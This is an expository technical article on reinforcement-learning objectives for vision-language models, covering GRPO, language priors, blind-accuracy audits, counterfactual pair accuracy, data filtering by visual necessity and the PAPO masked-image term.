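# Training objectives that reward vision-language models for relying on the image

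## Why a reward for correct answers does not teach a model to look

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text. People use such models to answer questions about photographs, read charts and solve geometry problems from a diagram. Since 2025, many developers have finished training with reinforcement learning. The model answers the same question several times, a program compares each answer with the known correct one, and an update makes the successful responses more likely. This usually raises benchmark scores. But the wording of many questions makes one answer likely even without the image, and a correct response earns the same reward whether or not it depends on the image. Researchers have therefore designed training objectives that build on the reward for correct answers and are meant to make the model rely on the image.

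### From image patches to the next word

The model divides the image into a grid of small patches. A vision encoder, a network trained on images, turns the patches into vectors, and a smaller network called the projector converts those vectors into visual tokens, which have the format that the language model uses for words. The question becomes a series of text tokens (words or pieces of words), and the language model receives both kinds of token as one sequence. It then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one as the next token, appends it to the sequence and repeats.

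Each new token draws on all the earlier ones through attention, a weighted average whose weights the model recomputes at every step. Nothing forces the model to give much weight to the visual tokens, so it can receive an image without making much use of it. In most of the experiments in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) froze the vision encoder and projector and trained only the language model. A given image therefore produced the same visual tokens before and after training, and any improvement had to come from what the language model did with them.

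Suppose a vision-language model is given a photograph of a banana and asked, "What colour is the banana?" Its language model was trained on a lot of text in which bananas are yellow, so it is likely to answer "yellow" with or without the photograph. This expectation, which comes from text alone, is called the language prior. If the banana in the photograph is yellow, the answer "yellow" doesn't show whether the model used the photograph or the prior.

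When an image contradicts the language prior, the model's answer gives a clue about whether it looked. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) describes making such images by asking a model what colour an object is, sampling from the five colours it rates least likely, and recolouring the object to match. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) pairs 469 recoloured images, including one of a blue strawberry, with two questions, one about the object's colour in the image and one about its usual colour. The prior is the right source for the question about the usual colour, and is a problem only when the model also uses it to answer the question about the colour in the image.

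### The reward and the GRPO objective

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs a question, an image and a known answer. A rule extracts the final answer from the model's response and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. Some trainers add a small reward for correct formatting. The reward does not depend on how the model reached its answer.

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems in text. The model in training is the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, and one response sampled from it is a rollout. For an image $I$ and a question $q$, GRPO samples a group of $G$ rollouts $o_1, \dots, o_G$ from the most recent copy of the policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, while Ye and colleagues used groups of five. Each rollout receives its reward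 $R_i$, and the algorithm converts the rewards into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

The advantage is positive for a rollout that scored above its group's average and negative for one that scored below it. PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second network to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves the memory the second network would need. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage.

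The policy then changes so as to maximise an objective that Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, write for images. In a slightly different notation it is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\bar{s}_1+\dots+\bar{s}_G}{G}\right]$$

where $\bar{s}_i$ is the average score of the tokens in rollout $i$. The token at position $t$ has the score

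$$s_{i,t}=\min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon_l,\,1+\epsilon_h)\,A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}]$$

which depends on the ratio

$$r_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,I,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,I,o_{i,<t})}$$

The ratio $r_{i,t}$ divides a token's probability under the updated policy by its probability when the rollout was sampled. A ratio of 1.1 means the update has made the token 10% more likely. Because the objective multiplies this ratio by the advantage, training makes tokens from above-average rollouts more likely and tokens from below-average rollouts less likely.

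Clipping limits the size of that push. With both bounds at 0.2, for example, a token from a successful rollout gets no further upward push once its ratio passes 1.2, and a token from a failed rollout gets no further downward push once its ratio drops below 0.8. The last term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes drift from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The reference is usually the model before reinforcement learning, although the training of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a reasoning model, periodically replaced it with the latest policy. If the starting model relied on its language prior, the penalty helps preserve that reliance.

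The same image $I$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio, so the objective never compares the policy's output on this image with its output on another image or with no image.

### Five rollouts for one banana

Suppose the photograph shows a yellow banana with a greenish stem, and the policy produces five rollouts. The rollouts marked "blind" would have been exactly as probable if the image had been blank.

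| Rollout | Source of the answer | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Colour of the peel in the photograph | yellow | 1 | +0.82 |
| 2 | Blind: bananas are yellow | yellow | 1 | +0.82 |
| 3 | Blind: bananas are yellow | yellow | 1 | +0.82 |
| 4 | Colour of the stem in the photograph | green | 0 | −1.22 |
| 5 | Blind: old bananas are brown | brown | 0 | −1.22 |

The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.24} \approx 0.49$, so a correct rollout gets $(1-0.6)/0.49 = 0.82$. The standard deviation is calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by the group size, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Dividing by one less than the group size would give 0.73 for a correct rollout and −1.10 for an incorrect one, which would not change the ranking.

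The two blind guesses earn the same credit as the rollout that took its answer from the peel. Rollout 4 used the photograph but looked at the wrong part of it, and the update lowers its probability as much as that of the blind guess "brown". Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Attend to Evidence* that a correct answer may come from the relevant region, a language prior or luck, and that a wrong answer may come from a reasoning error after the model has looked closely at the right region.

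Dividing by the standard deviation can make this worse. When only one rollout in five is correct, the mean is 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.4 and the one success has an advantage of 2.0. If that success was a lucky blind guess, its advantage is more than twice that of a grounded answer in the table. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) discusses a variant without the division. This variant removes the bias toward questions whose rewards vary little, but it also gives less weight to a rare success on a hard question, even when that success is worth learning from.

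A reward for correct answers discourages guessing without the image only to the extent that the training set contains examples where the guess is wrong, such as photographs of blue bananas. If 95 photographs in 100 show yellow bananas, a policy that always answers "yellow" earns 0.95 on average, while a policy that reads the colour from the image but misreads one photograph in ten earns 0.90. The policy that uses the image earns more only when its error rate is below 5%.

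An occasional photograph of a blue banana doesn't teach the model much either, because GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of rollouts. Ye and colleagues give the probability that a group contains both correct and incorrect rollouts as $1-p^G-(1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the chance that a single rollout is correct and $G$ is the number of rollouts. If the policy answers "yellow" 98% of the time and "blue" otherwise, whatever the photograph shows, then $p$ is 0.98 for a yellow banana and 0.02 for a blue one. With five rollouts, the formula gives about 0.10 in both cases. In about nine groups out of ten, all the rewards are equal and every advantage is zero, so the photograph of the blue banana does nothing to correct the habit of answering "yellow".

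### Evidence from training runs

The clearest evidence comes from a control experiment that Ye and colleagues ran on geometry problems. They replaced every training image with a uniform gray canvas, then tested with the real images. A model with 3 billion parameters still improved roughly half as much as it did when trained on real images, and a model with 7 billion improved nearly four fifths as much. The larger model could therefore learn most of what the reward taught it without any visual information.

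Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, tracked this process during the training of an 8-billion-parameter model that answered multiple-choice questions about videos. At intervals, he shuffled the frames of held-out videos and measured the share of answers that stayed the same. The share was between 0.75 and 0.78 for roughly the first 16 training steps, then rose to 0.91 within about a dozen steps. A run with a second random seed gave nearly the same result. Shuffling leaves each frame intact, however, so the model may still have been using what the frames show. The result establishes only that this one model came to depend less on the order of events.

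Wang and colleagues examined 200 errors of a GRPO-trained model by hand and traced 67% of them to misreading the image. They attribute this to the lack of any incentive for grounded responses in the GRPO objective. They examined the model only after training, so the count is consistent with that explanation but does not prove it. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) reports that RLVR raised answer accuracy but also made correct answers with inconsistent reasoning much more frequent. The share of responses with both a correct answer and consistent reasoning did not improve.

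### Image dependence and grounding

The natural remedy is to measure how much the output depends on the image and to reward more of it. Image dependence is the amount by which the output changes when someone changes or removes the image, and the usual yardstick is the KL divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same words it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

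Let the vocabulary hold just two words, "green" and "yellow". With a photograph of an unripe banana the policy gives them the probabilities (0.8, 0.2), and without it (0.2, 0.8). Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = 0.8\,\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} + 0.2\,\ln\frac{0.2}{0.8} = 1.11 - 0.28 = 0.83 \text{ nats}$$

where a nat is the unit that goes with the natural logarithm. Identical distributions give zero. There is no upper limit: the value grows without bound as $Q$ gives a vanishing probability to a word that $P$ favours. In general, swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes the result, although in this mirrored example it does not.

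A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, so GRPO estimates its penalty from the tokens it samples. For each one, it computes $x - \ln x - 1$, where $x = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$. With $P$ as the policy and $Q$ as the reference, this gives 0.64 for "green" and 1.61 for "yellow". The average, weighted by how often the policy picks each word, is again 0.83.

GRPO subtracts the divergence between the policy and its reference on the same image, whereas a masked-image objective adds the divergence between the policy's outputs with the full image and with part of it hidden. But this divergence does not depend on which answer is correct. If the photograph had shown a ripe banana, the same probabilities would still have given 0.83 nats, even though the image would have moved the policy from the right answer to the wrong one.

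Grounding requires a model to answer correctly because of what the image shows. A counterfactual pair helps distinguish this from merely answering correctly. The pair is two images that differ in one fact, with the same question asked about both, and that fact changes the correct answer. Here the images are a photograph of a yellow banana and a copy with the banana recoloured blue.

| Policy | Answer for the yellow banana | Answer for the blue banana | Answer changes with the image | Both correct |
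|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | yellow | yellow | no | no |
| Image-dependent, not grounded | green | purple | yes | no |
| Grounded | yellow | blue | yes | yes |

The policy that answers "green" and then "purple" depends completely on the image and is wrong both times. An objective that rewards only a change in the answer would rate it above the blind policy, which gets one photograph right. Image dependence is therefore necessary for grounding but not sufficient, and an increase in it during training does not by itself show that the model reads images better. Ye and colleagues give credit for such a pair only when both answers are correct. The green-and-purple policy then scores zero, as does any policy that ignores the image and always picks its most probable answer.

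A trainer who wants a model to rely on the image can change the questions, the loss, the training pairs or the verifier. The questions can be ones that nobody could answer without the image. Using such questions, Ye and colleagues raised a model's accuracy at finding a point in a crowded plot from 0.425 to 0.875 with standard GRPO and an ordinary correctness reward. The loss can include a term that favors a different output when part of the image is missing. The training pairs can contrast an image with an altered copy, or a faithful description with a false one, so that the model learns from the difference. The verifier can check what a response claims about the image as well as its final answer, but its mistakes then affect the training.

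## Checking whether the training questions need the image

Before adding anything to the objective, a trainer can check how much the questions depend on their images by comparing the starting model's accuracy on the full set with and without the images. If removing the images hardly lowers accuracy, a policy can get much of the reward without using them.

### Correcting blind accuracy for chance

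The simplest measure is blind accuracy divided by accuracy with the image. On multiple-choice questions this ratio is misleading, because guessing earns points in both conditions. Ye and colleagues therefore subtract the chance level from both accuracies:

$$\rho_{\text{blind}}=\frac{a_{\text{blind}}-c}{a_{\text{image}}-c}$$

Here $c$ is the accuracy of random guessing, which is the average of $1/k$ over multiple-choice questions with $k$ options and zero for questions with free-form answers. The result is the chance-corrected blind retention, the share of above-chance accuracy that remains without the image. It is 0 if the blind model does no better than guessing and 1 if the image makes no difference to accuracy. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, before reinforcement learning.

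| Benchmark | With image | Blind | Chance | Uncorrected ratio | Blind retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 0.493 | 0.409 | 0.377 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MathVerse, multiple choice | 0.465 | 0.394 | 0.260 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MathVista, multiple choice | 0.725 | 0.512 | 0.332 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| MathVista, free-form | 0.504 | 0.115 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| MMStar | 0.554 | 0.261 | 0.269 | 0.47 | −0.03 |

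BLINK, a test of visual perception, and the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, look similar until the scores are corrected for chance. Guessing would produce nearly all of the model's blind score on BLINK. Its accuracy there is 0.116 above chance with the image and 0.032 above chance without it, which gives a retention of 0.27 when calculated from unrounded accuracies. On MathVerse, its accuracy is 0.205 above chance with the image and 0.134 above chance without it, so the model keeps about two thirds of its above-chance accuracy when it has only the text.

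The corrected ratio is unstable when accuracy with the image is close to chance, because the denominator is then small. The 95% interval for BLINK runs from 0.09 to 0.45, although it still doesn't overlap with the interval for MathVerse, 0.57 to 0.74. Choosing the wrong chance level can also reverse the conclusion. On HallusionBench, retention is 0.79 if chance is set to zero and −0.26 if the questions are treated as yes-or-no, with chance at one half. Trainers should therefore report multiple-choice and free-form questions separately.

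Retention also depends on the model. On free-form questions from ViRL39K, a public corpus for RLVR, Gemma-3 kept 73% of its accuracy without the image and InternVL3-9B kept 49%. The audit is therefore most useful when run on the model to be trained. Responses also depend on how the image is removed. On coordinate plots, Ye and colleagues found that Qwen models usually gave one default answer when given a gray canvas, and refused to answer only when there was no image.

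A model that answers a question correctly one time in ten without the image will usually fail a test that samples only one answer, but reinforcement learning still rewards it whenever it is right. Ye and colleagues sampled 16 answers with the image and 16 without it per training question, using the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, and calculated the difference between the two success rates. On ordinary ViRL39K questions, the image raised the success rate by an average of 12.6 percentage points.

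### Removing the image only at test

Researchers use "blind" for two different experiments. In one, they remove the images at test time to check whether a finished model uses them. In the other, they remove the images only during training to check whether the model's improvement came from them.

In *Thinking with Deltas*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed the images only at test time. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ViRL39K with its images, once with GRPO and once with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and tested both policies on six benchmarks. The GRPO policy averaged 0.620 with the real images, 0.598 with blank (black or white) images and 0.583 with text alone. The DAPO policy averaged 0.558, 0.554 and 0.563, so it did slightly better without images than with the real ones. On MathVista, the DAPO policy's accuracy rose from 0.619 to 0.654 when a blank image replaced the real one. Gao and colleagues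 conclude that RLVR turns models into "blind reasoners", and they propose an objective that rewards the model for changing its output when part of the image is missing.

The GRPO policy kept 94% of its accuracy without images. This figure is not corrected for guessing, but guessing cannot explain much of it, because even if chance accuracy were 25% on all six benchmarks, the corrected figure would be 90%.

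A comparison with work by Ye and colleagues casts more doubt on the result. They also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO and tested it on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams.

| Training of the 7B model | Images in training | Accuracy with real images | Accuracy with blank images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on ViRL39K | real | 0.402 | 0.378 |
| DAPO on ViRL39K | real | 0.359 | 0.349 |
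| GRPO on Geometry3K | real | 0.483 | 0.125 |
| GRPO on Geometry3K | gray canvas | 0.428 | 0.131 |

Gao and colleagues' two ViRL39K policies lost almost no accuracy without the diagrams, while the policy that Ye and colleagues trained on real diagrams lost about three quarters of its accuracy. Different training data and scoring rules might explain part of this gap, but it is very large for the same model and benchmark.

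One example in *Thinking with Deltas* looks suspicious. On a MathVista question about a bar chart of sales, the DAPO policy's text-only response contains six exact sales figures, all matching those in its response to the real chart. Gao and colleagues call them hallucinated, but a model is very unlikely to guess six numbers correctly. The policy may have memorized the benchmark or received the chart by mistake, or Gemini-3-Pro may have added the numbers when it shortened the responses for display. The results also contain a smaller error. The text-only accuracy of 0.341 for GRPO on MathVista contradicts the average and difference reported with it, which imply 0.620. The claim that RLVR-trained models do as well without images should be independently replicated before anyone relies on it.

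### Removing the image during training

Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Geometry3K under four conditions, including the gray-canvas one described earlier. Depending on the condition, each question came with its real diagram, a text description of the diagram, a uniform gray canvas or nothing else. The model that wrote the descriptions had not seen the questions. Each condition had three 100-step runs with different random seeds, and every trained model answered 601 held-out problems.

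| What accompanied each training question | Accuracy with real test images | Gain over the untrained model | Share of the real-image gain | Accuracy with gray test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (untrained model) | 0.175 | – | – | 0.090 |
| Real diagram | 0.413 | +0.238 | 1 | 0.109 |
| Text description | 0.346 | +0.171 | 0.72 | 0.114 |
| Nothing | 0.312 | +0.137 | 0.57 | 0.105 |
| Gray canvas | 0.299 | +0.125 | 0.52 | 0.104 |

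Training the 7B model with real diagrams raised the number of problems it solved from 141 to 290, while training it with gray canvases raised the number to 257. The gain from gray canvases was therefore 116 problems, or 78% of the 149-problem gain from real diagrams (95% interval: 64% to 92%). This estimate comes from one run per condition.

A model trained on gray images learns, in part, to state its answer in a form that the grader can read. But on the 497 problems where the untrained 3B model already gave a readable answer, training on gray images still recovered 51% of the gain from training on real images. This improvement from gray images may come from habits such as setting up the algebra more carefully, which would help with or without a diagram.

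All the trained models needed the images at test time, including those given none during reinforcement learning. With gray test images, every condition scored between 0.10 and 0.12. Removing the images at test time would therefore have made the gray-trained model look properly dependent on them, although its training had taught it nothing from images.

The audit before training would not have revealed the problem either. With a gray canvas, the untrained 7B model solved only 8% of the problems, yet blind training produced most of the gain. Evidently, a few problems that the policy can solve without the diagram are enough for GRPO to strengthen habits that carry over to the rest. Anyone claiming that a model learned from images therefore needs a control run with the same questions, reward and number of steps, but with gray images.

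### Pair accuracy and three kinds of question

To find out which visual skills had changed, Ye and colleagues built coordinate plots in which they could alter one fact at a time. One plot has eight labeled points, and the question is: "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" The lowest point, K8, lies at (−1, −1), so the answer is −1. In a second version, K8 lies at (6, −1). It is still the lowest point, but the answer to the same question is now 6.

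An easier question can use the same plot. If the question names K8, the model only has to find that label and read its position, which Ye and colleagues call find-and-bind. If an arrow also marks K8, the model only has to read a value (cued readout). The original question gives only a relation, "the smallest y-coordinate", so the model has to work out which point fits before it can read anything (discovery).

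Pair accuracy is the share of these counterfactual pairs for which both answers are right. Let $C_{j,a}$ be 1 if the model answers correctly for the first image of pair $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $C_{j,b}$ be the same for the second image. Over $N$ pairs,

$$\text{PairAcc}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}C_{j,a}\,C_{j,b}$$

A model that ignores the image and always picks its most probable answer scores zero on a pair of questions whose correct answers are −1 and 6, because it gives the same answer to both. Under ordinary accuracy, it could score one half by answering −1 every time. The zero score is guaranteed only if the model answers deterministically. A blind model that samples −1 half the time and 6 half the time would solve a quarter of such pairs by chance.

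Measured this way, ordinary training on Geometry3K improved the 3B model's reading (cued readout) but not its search (find-and-bind). Pair accuracy on cued readout started at 0.320 and rose by 0.143 after training with real diagrams and by 0.138 after training with gray canvases. Pair accuracy on find-and-bind started at 0.455. It rose by 0.018 with real diagrams, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change, and fell by 0.028 with gray canvases. For the 7B model, real diagrams raised find-and-bind accuracy by 0.035, while gray canvases made no clear difference.

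### Grounding can fall while the benchmark score holds

In two longer runs, Ye and colleagues trained the 3B model on real Geometry3K diagrams for 400 steps. This time they also trained the vision encoder.

| Step | Geometry3K accuracy, run 1 | Geometry3K accuracy, run 2 | Find-and-bind pair accuracy, run 1 | Find-and-bind pair accuracy, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.455 | 0.455 |
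| 100 | 0.431 | 0.428 | 0.477 | 0.465 |
| 200 | 0.483 | 0.496 | 0.450 | 0.447 |
| 400 | 0.436 | 0.453 | 0.407 | 0.413 |

By the end of training, both runs were much better than the untrained model at geometry but worse at finding a named point. Run 1's final benchmark score was almost the same as its score at step 100, although 137 of the 601 problems had switched between right and wrong since then.

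The cause is uncertain, because the long runs differed from the 100-step runs in the number of steps, the trainable encoder, the selection of problems and the reward. There is some evidence from the earlier experiment, where each of the three gray-trained models failed 45 to 51 find-and-bind pairs that the untrained model had solved, largely the same ones. All three models got 40 questions from these pairs wrong, and they gave the same wrong answer on 39 of them, most often 1 where the correct answer was −1. At least one model trained on real diagrams made the same mistake on 29 of the 39. The content of the training images therefore cannot have produced these errors. Reinforcement learning on geometry text seems to have strengthened some habit, such as dropping a minus sign, that overrode what the model could previously read.

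### Training on questions that no one can answer blind

Ye and colleagues conclude that a good training question must require the image for a correct answer, and that the model must already answer it correctly some of the time, so that its groups of rollouts contain both right and wrong answers.

They built a training set of 720 scenes to meet both conditions. Each scene has 8 or 12 points and comes in two versions. In a third of the scenes, the target moves, as K8 does. In another third, a different point becomes the lowest (or fits whatever relation the question uses). In the remaining third, the image changes but the answer stays the same, so a policy that changes its answer whenever the image changes would be wrong. Each version comes with a discovery question and a simpler one about which labeled point fits the relation, for a total of 2,880 prompts. In the audit, the untrained 7B model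 answered correctly without the image in only 133 of 46,080 attempts. For 93% of the prompts, the model succeeded more often with the image, and its attempts with the image included both right and wrong answers.

Training used ordinary GRPO on the 7B model. Half of the reward was for a correct answer and half for the right format. The two versions of a scene were separate training examples, and the objective didn't compare them, so any incentive to look at the image came from the questions.

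The main test used new scenes with 20 points, more crowded than any in training. Accuracy on individual discovery questions rose from 0.425 to 0.740 after 30 steps and to 0.875 after 100. Of the 50 pairs of questions in which the target moved, the model solved 14 before training and 40 after it. Results varied little between runs. Four random seeds gave between 0.730 and 0.760 at step 30, and a second seed trained to step 100 reached 0.895. The training reward passed 0.97 by step 13, but accuracy on the 12-point and 20-point development scenes kept rising until step 75, so stopping when the reward levels off would lose much of the improvement.

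#### Gray images at test and in training

Without the image, the trained model does no better than guessing. With gray test images, it got none of the 200 discovery questions right. That zero is partly luck, because the model's default answer was 0 and no point in these scenes has that coordinate. There are 14 possible coordinates, so a model that always guessed one of them would be right about 7% of the time. On a larger set of scenes, every model, including the untrained one, scored between 6.9% and 7.8% without the image.

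Training on gray images also removed the gain. Over four seeds, the gray-trained models scored on average 0.033 below the untrained model and 0.354 below the models trained on real images when tested with real images at step 30. On Geometry3K, by contrast, gray training had recovered at least half of the gain. The results differ because the gray-trained policies here found correct answers in at most 5% of rollouts at step 30, so the format reward was almost all they had to learn from.

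#### A caption that answers the question

In a third control, Ye and colleagues kept the real images but added a shortcut to the prompt, a caption of each training image written by a 72-billion-parameter model that had not seen the question. From the caption alone, the untrained model could answer 58% of the discovery questions about 8-point scenes and 44% of those about 12-point scenes.

The policy still earned nearly the full reward by step 30. But when tested on the 20-point scenes with the image alone, its gain was 0.120, against 0.323 for the same three seeds trained without captions, a 63% reduction. Adding captions at test time raised accuracy to 0.655 at most, still below every run trained without captions, so the unfamiliar prompt format does not explain the gap.

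This control is closer to real training data than the gray canvas, because the image was present throughout and the reward curve looked normal. The untrained model could answer only about half of the training questions from the captions, so the policy must have learned to use the captions better, or to use the image when they were not enough. The gain of 0.120 suggests that it sometimes used the image. Adding machine-written descriptions or extracted text to prompts may unintentionally create the same shortcut.

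#### How far the skill carries over

Training on discovery also improved find-and-bind, a task the model was not trained on. On 600 pairs that predate the training set, pair accuracy rose from 0.768 to 0.948, while gray training changed it by 0.002 at step 30. The model had therefore learned to find points in coordinate plots generally, not just in scenes from its training set.

Evidence from outside such plots is limited. Accuracy on a separate cued-readout task in another visual format rose by at most 0.053, and accuracy on a table-reading task was already 0.993 before training. It is also not enough for the training questions to need the image. When Ye and colleagues trained on a second constructed corpus with three question templates, cued readout improved by 0.15 to 0.23 in all four configurations, but find-and-bind did not improve in any of them.

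All the scenes are synthetic, and they trained only Qwen2.5-VL models, though they also audited Gemma-3 and InternVL3. Photographs pose a harder problem, because nobody can generate them from a list of coordinates, and a trainer would first have to measure whether each question needs its photograph.

### Mixing constructed and ordinary questions

A policy trained only on coordinate plots loses other skills. Ye and colleagues varied the share of constructed questions while keeping the model, reward and total number of prompts fixed. Each row below is a single run of 30 steps.

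| Share of constructed questions | Gain on 20-point discovery | Accuracy on held-out ViRL39K questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.010 | 0.548 |
| 1/3 | +0.275 | 0.519 |
| 2/3 | +0.270 | 0.522 |
| 1 | +0.330 | 0.419 |

Using constructed questions for one third of the training mixture was enough to achieve more than 80% of the largest discovery gain. The untrained model scored 0.509 on the ViRL39K questions, so training on this mixture preserved the model's ordinary ability but missed most of the improvement that ordinary training would have produced. With constructed questions only, accuracy on the multiple-choice items fell from 0.640 to 0.325, while accuracy on numeric and free-text answers fell only slightly. The constructed set contains no multiple-choice questions, so some of that drop may be due to format.

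The mixture did not make the model rely more on images in general. On BLINK, its accuracy went from 0.536 to 0.547 and its blind retention from 0.247 to 0.252, and neither change is meaningful. Training on the constructed questions taught it only to find the right point in a plot.

### Selecting questions from existing data

Building new questions takes work, and a trainer may already have hundreds of thousands of ordinary ones. Dong, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *VisNec*, select those for which the image matters most. They work with supervised instruction tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce a reference response and there is no reward. For an image $v$, an instruction $t$ and a reference response $y$, the visual necessity score is

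$$S(v,t,y)=\mathcal{L}(y\mid t)-\mathcal{L}(y\mid t,v)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, the average negative log-probability of the response's tokens. To compute the blind loss, they replace the visual tokens with padding and block all attention to them. A positive score means that the image makes the reference response more likely.

Suppose a model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.95 with a photograph of a yellow banana and 0.90 without it. The score is $\ln(0.95/0.90)=0.05$, so the photograph adds almost no information. If the banana is blue, and the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.60 with the photograph and 0.02 without it, the score is $\ln(0.60/0.02)=3.4$.

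Dong and colleagues discard every example with a score of zero or below. They sort the questions into 20 clusters by meaning, so that one type of task doesn't crowd out the rest, and keep the highest-scoring examples in each cluster. Across ten benchmarks, training on 15% of the LLaVA-665K data set gave 100.2% of the full set's performance, and training on 15% of Vision-Flan-186K gave 115.8%. Much of the data was therefore dispensable, but these results don't show that the model came to rely more on images, because the benchmarks measure accuracy with the image present, which blind training can also raise.

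Negative scores often reveal bad labels. In one example with a score of −1.21, an indoor scene is labeled as outdoors. But a negative score can also mean that the model misread a correctly labeled image. Suppose the question "What color is the fruit?" comes with a photograph of a blue banana. Without the image, the model might give "blue" a probability of 0.05. With it, the model recognizes a banana and relies more on its language prior that bananas are yellow, so the probability falls to 0.02. The score is −0.92, and the filter discards a photograph that contradicts the prior. The model would learn little from that photograph with GRPO either, as long as almost every rollout is wrong. Instead of discarding a question that is too hard, someone constructing the questions can make an easier version, for example by putting fewer points in a plot.

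The cutoff at zero has another weakness. Models do not normally receive padding in place of an image, so the padding may distort the blind loss. Dong and colleagues argue that a systematic distortion cancels out because they rank examples against each other. This is true of the ranking within a cluster, but the distortion could still change which examples fall at or below zero and are discarded.

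Filtering can create a new shortcut. If it removes the yellow bananas because their color is predictable, the remaining bananas are mostly not yellow, and a policy can earn reward by learning that questions about bananas have unusual answers. A counterfactual pair prevents this because the same question appears with both answers, so its wording favors neither. Existing data sets rarely contain such pairs, and filtering cannot add them.

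A high score also does not show what the model has to do with the image. In the highest-scoring example that Dong and colleagues show, at 3.47, the model must describe regions of the image at given coordinates. This requires the image, but the instruction gives the location, much as the arrow does in cued readout. A filter that favored such examples could select thousands of questions that need the image without giving the model any practice at finding the relevant part itself.

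Filtering keeps natural photographs and a wide range of tasks, which coordinate plots lack. It also takes little compute, since the score needs two passes through the model per example, whereas the audit by Ye and colleagues needs 32 sampled answers. For reinforcement learning, the sampled answers are the better guide because they measure how often the policy would earn the reward without the image, while the loss measures only how well it predicts one reference text. Ye and colleagues used their audit to describe the training questions, not to filter them, so it is still unknown how much of the discovery gain a well-filtered ViRL39K could have produced.

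## Rewarding a different output when the image is masked

A trainer who cannot replace the questions can change the objective instead. Perception-Aware Policy Optimization (PAPO; Wang et al., released July 2025, published at ICLR 2026) keeps GRPO's questions and its reward for correct answers, but adds a term that grows when hiding most of the image changes the probability the model assigns to its own response. The term doesn't require new labels, a reward model or a stronger model to imitate, so a trainer can add it to an existing GRPO run.

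### One rollout, scored twice

PAPO samples and rewards rollouts as GRPO does, five per question. The trainer then makes a masked copy of the image by dividing it into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and blackening each square with probability 0.6. It runs the existing rollout through the policy again, with the masked image in the prompt, and records the probability the policy now gives each token.

Suppose that, in the unripe banana example, the policy gives "green" a probability of 0.8 with the full image and 0.2 with the masked one. Seeing the masked patches makes "green" four times as likely. If the policy had relied on the question alone, the two probabilities would be about equal.

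For each token, PAPO extends the GRPO score $s_{i,t}$ to

$$s_{i,t}+\gamma\,D_{i,t}-\eta_1H_{i,t}-\eta_2H^{\text{mask}}_{i,t}$$

$D_{i,t}$ estimates the KL divergence between the policy's output with the full image and its output with the masked image, and $\gamma$ is the weight on this term, usually 0.01 or 0.02. The term has a plus sign, unlike GRPO's reference penalty, because it is meant to push the two outputs apart.

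The last two terms penalize the policy's entropy, which measures its uncertainty about the next token, once with the full image and once with the masked one. Wang and colleagues added this pair, which they call the Double Entropy Loss, to keep training stable. They used it for the 7B model at $\gamma=0.02$, with $\eta_1=\eta_2=0.05$, but not for the 3B model trained with GRPO. The July 2025 version of the paper has plus signs in front of both entropy terms, which would reward uncertainty. The minus signs in the later version are the intended ones, because in both versions Wang and colleagues explain that the entropies should stay low.

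Scoring each rollout a second time lengthened a training step from 361 to 428 seconds (19%) for the 3B model and from 259 to 367 seconds (42%) for the 7B model. These timings contradict Wang and colleagues' claim on their project page, *PAPO* (2025), that the method needs no additional computational resources.

### Which ratio goes into the estimate

GRPO estimates its KL penalty for each sampled token as $y-\ln y-1$, where $y$ is the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. PAPO uses the token's probability given the masked image in place of the reference model's probability, so $y$ should be the masked-image probability divided by the full-image probability. For "green", $y$ is $0.2/0.8=0.25$, and the estimate is $0.25-\ln 0.25-1=0.64$.

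Wang and colleagues print the formula with the ratio inverted, dividing the full-image probability by the masked one. This gives $0.8/0.2=4$ and an estimate of $4-\ln 4-1=1.61$. Seeing what each version measures requires averaging over the words that the policy would sample with the full image.

| Sampled word | Probability, full image | Probability, masked image | Estimate with masked/full | Estimate with full/masked |
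|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| yellow | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| Average over samples | | | 0.83 | 1.42 |

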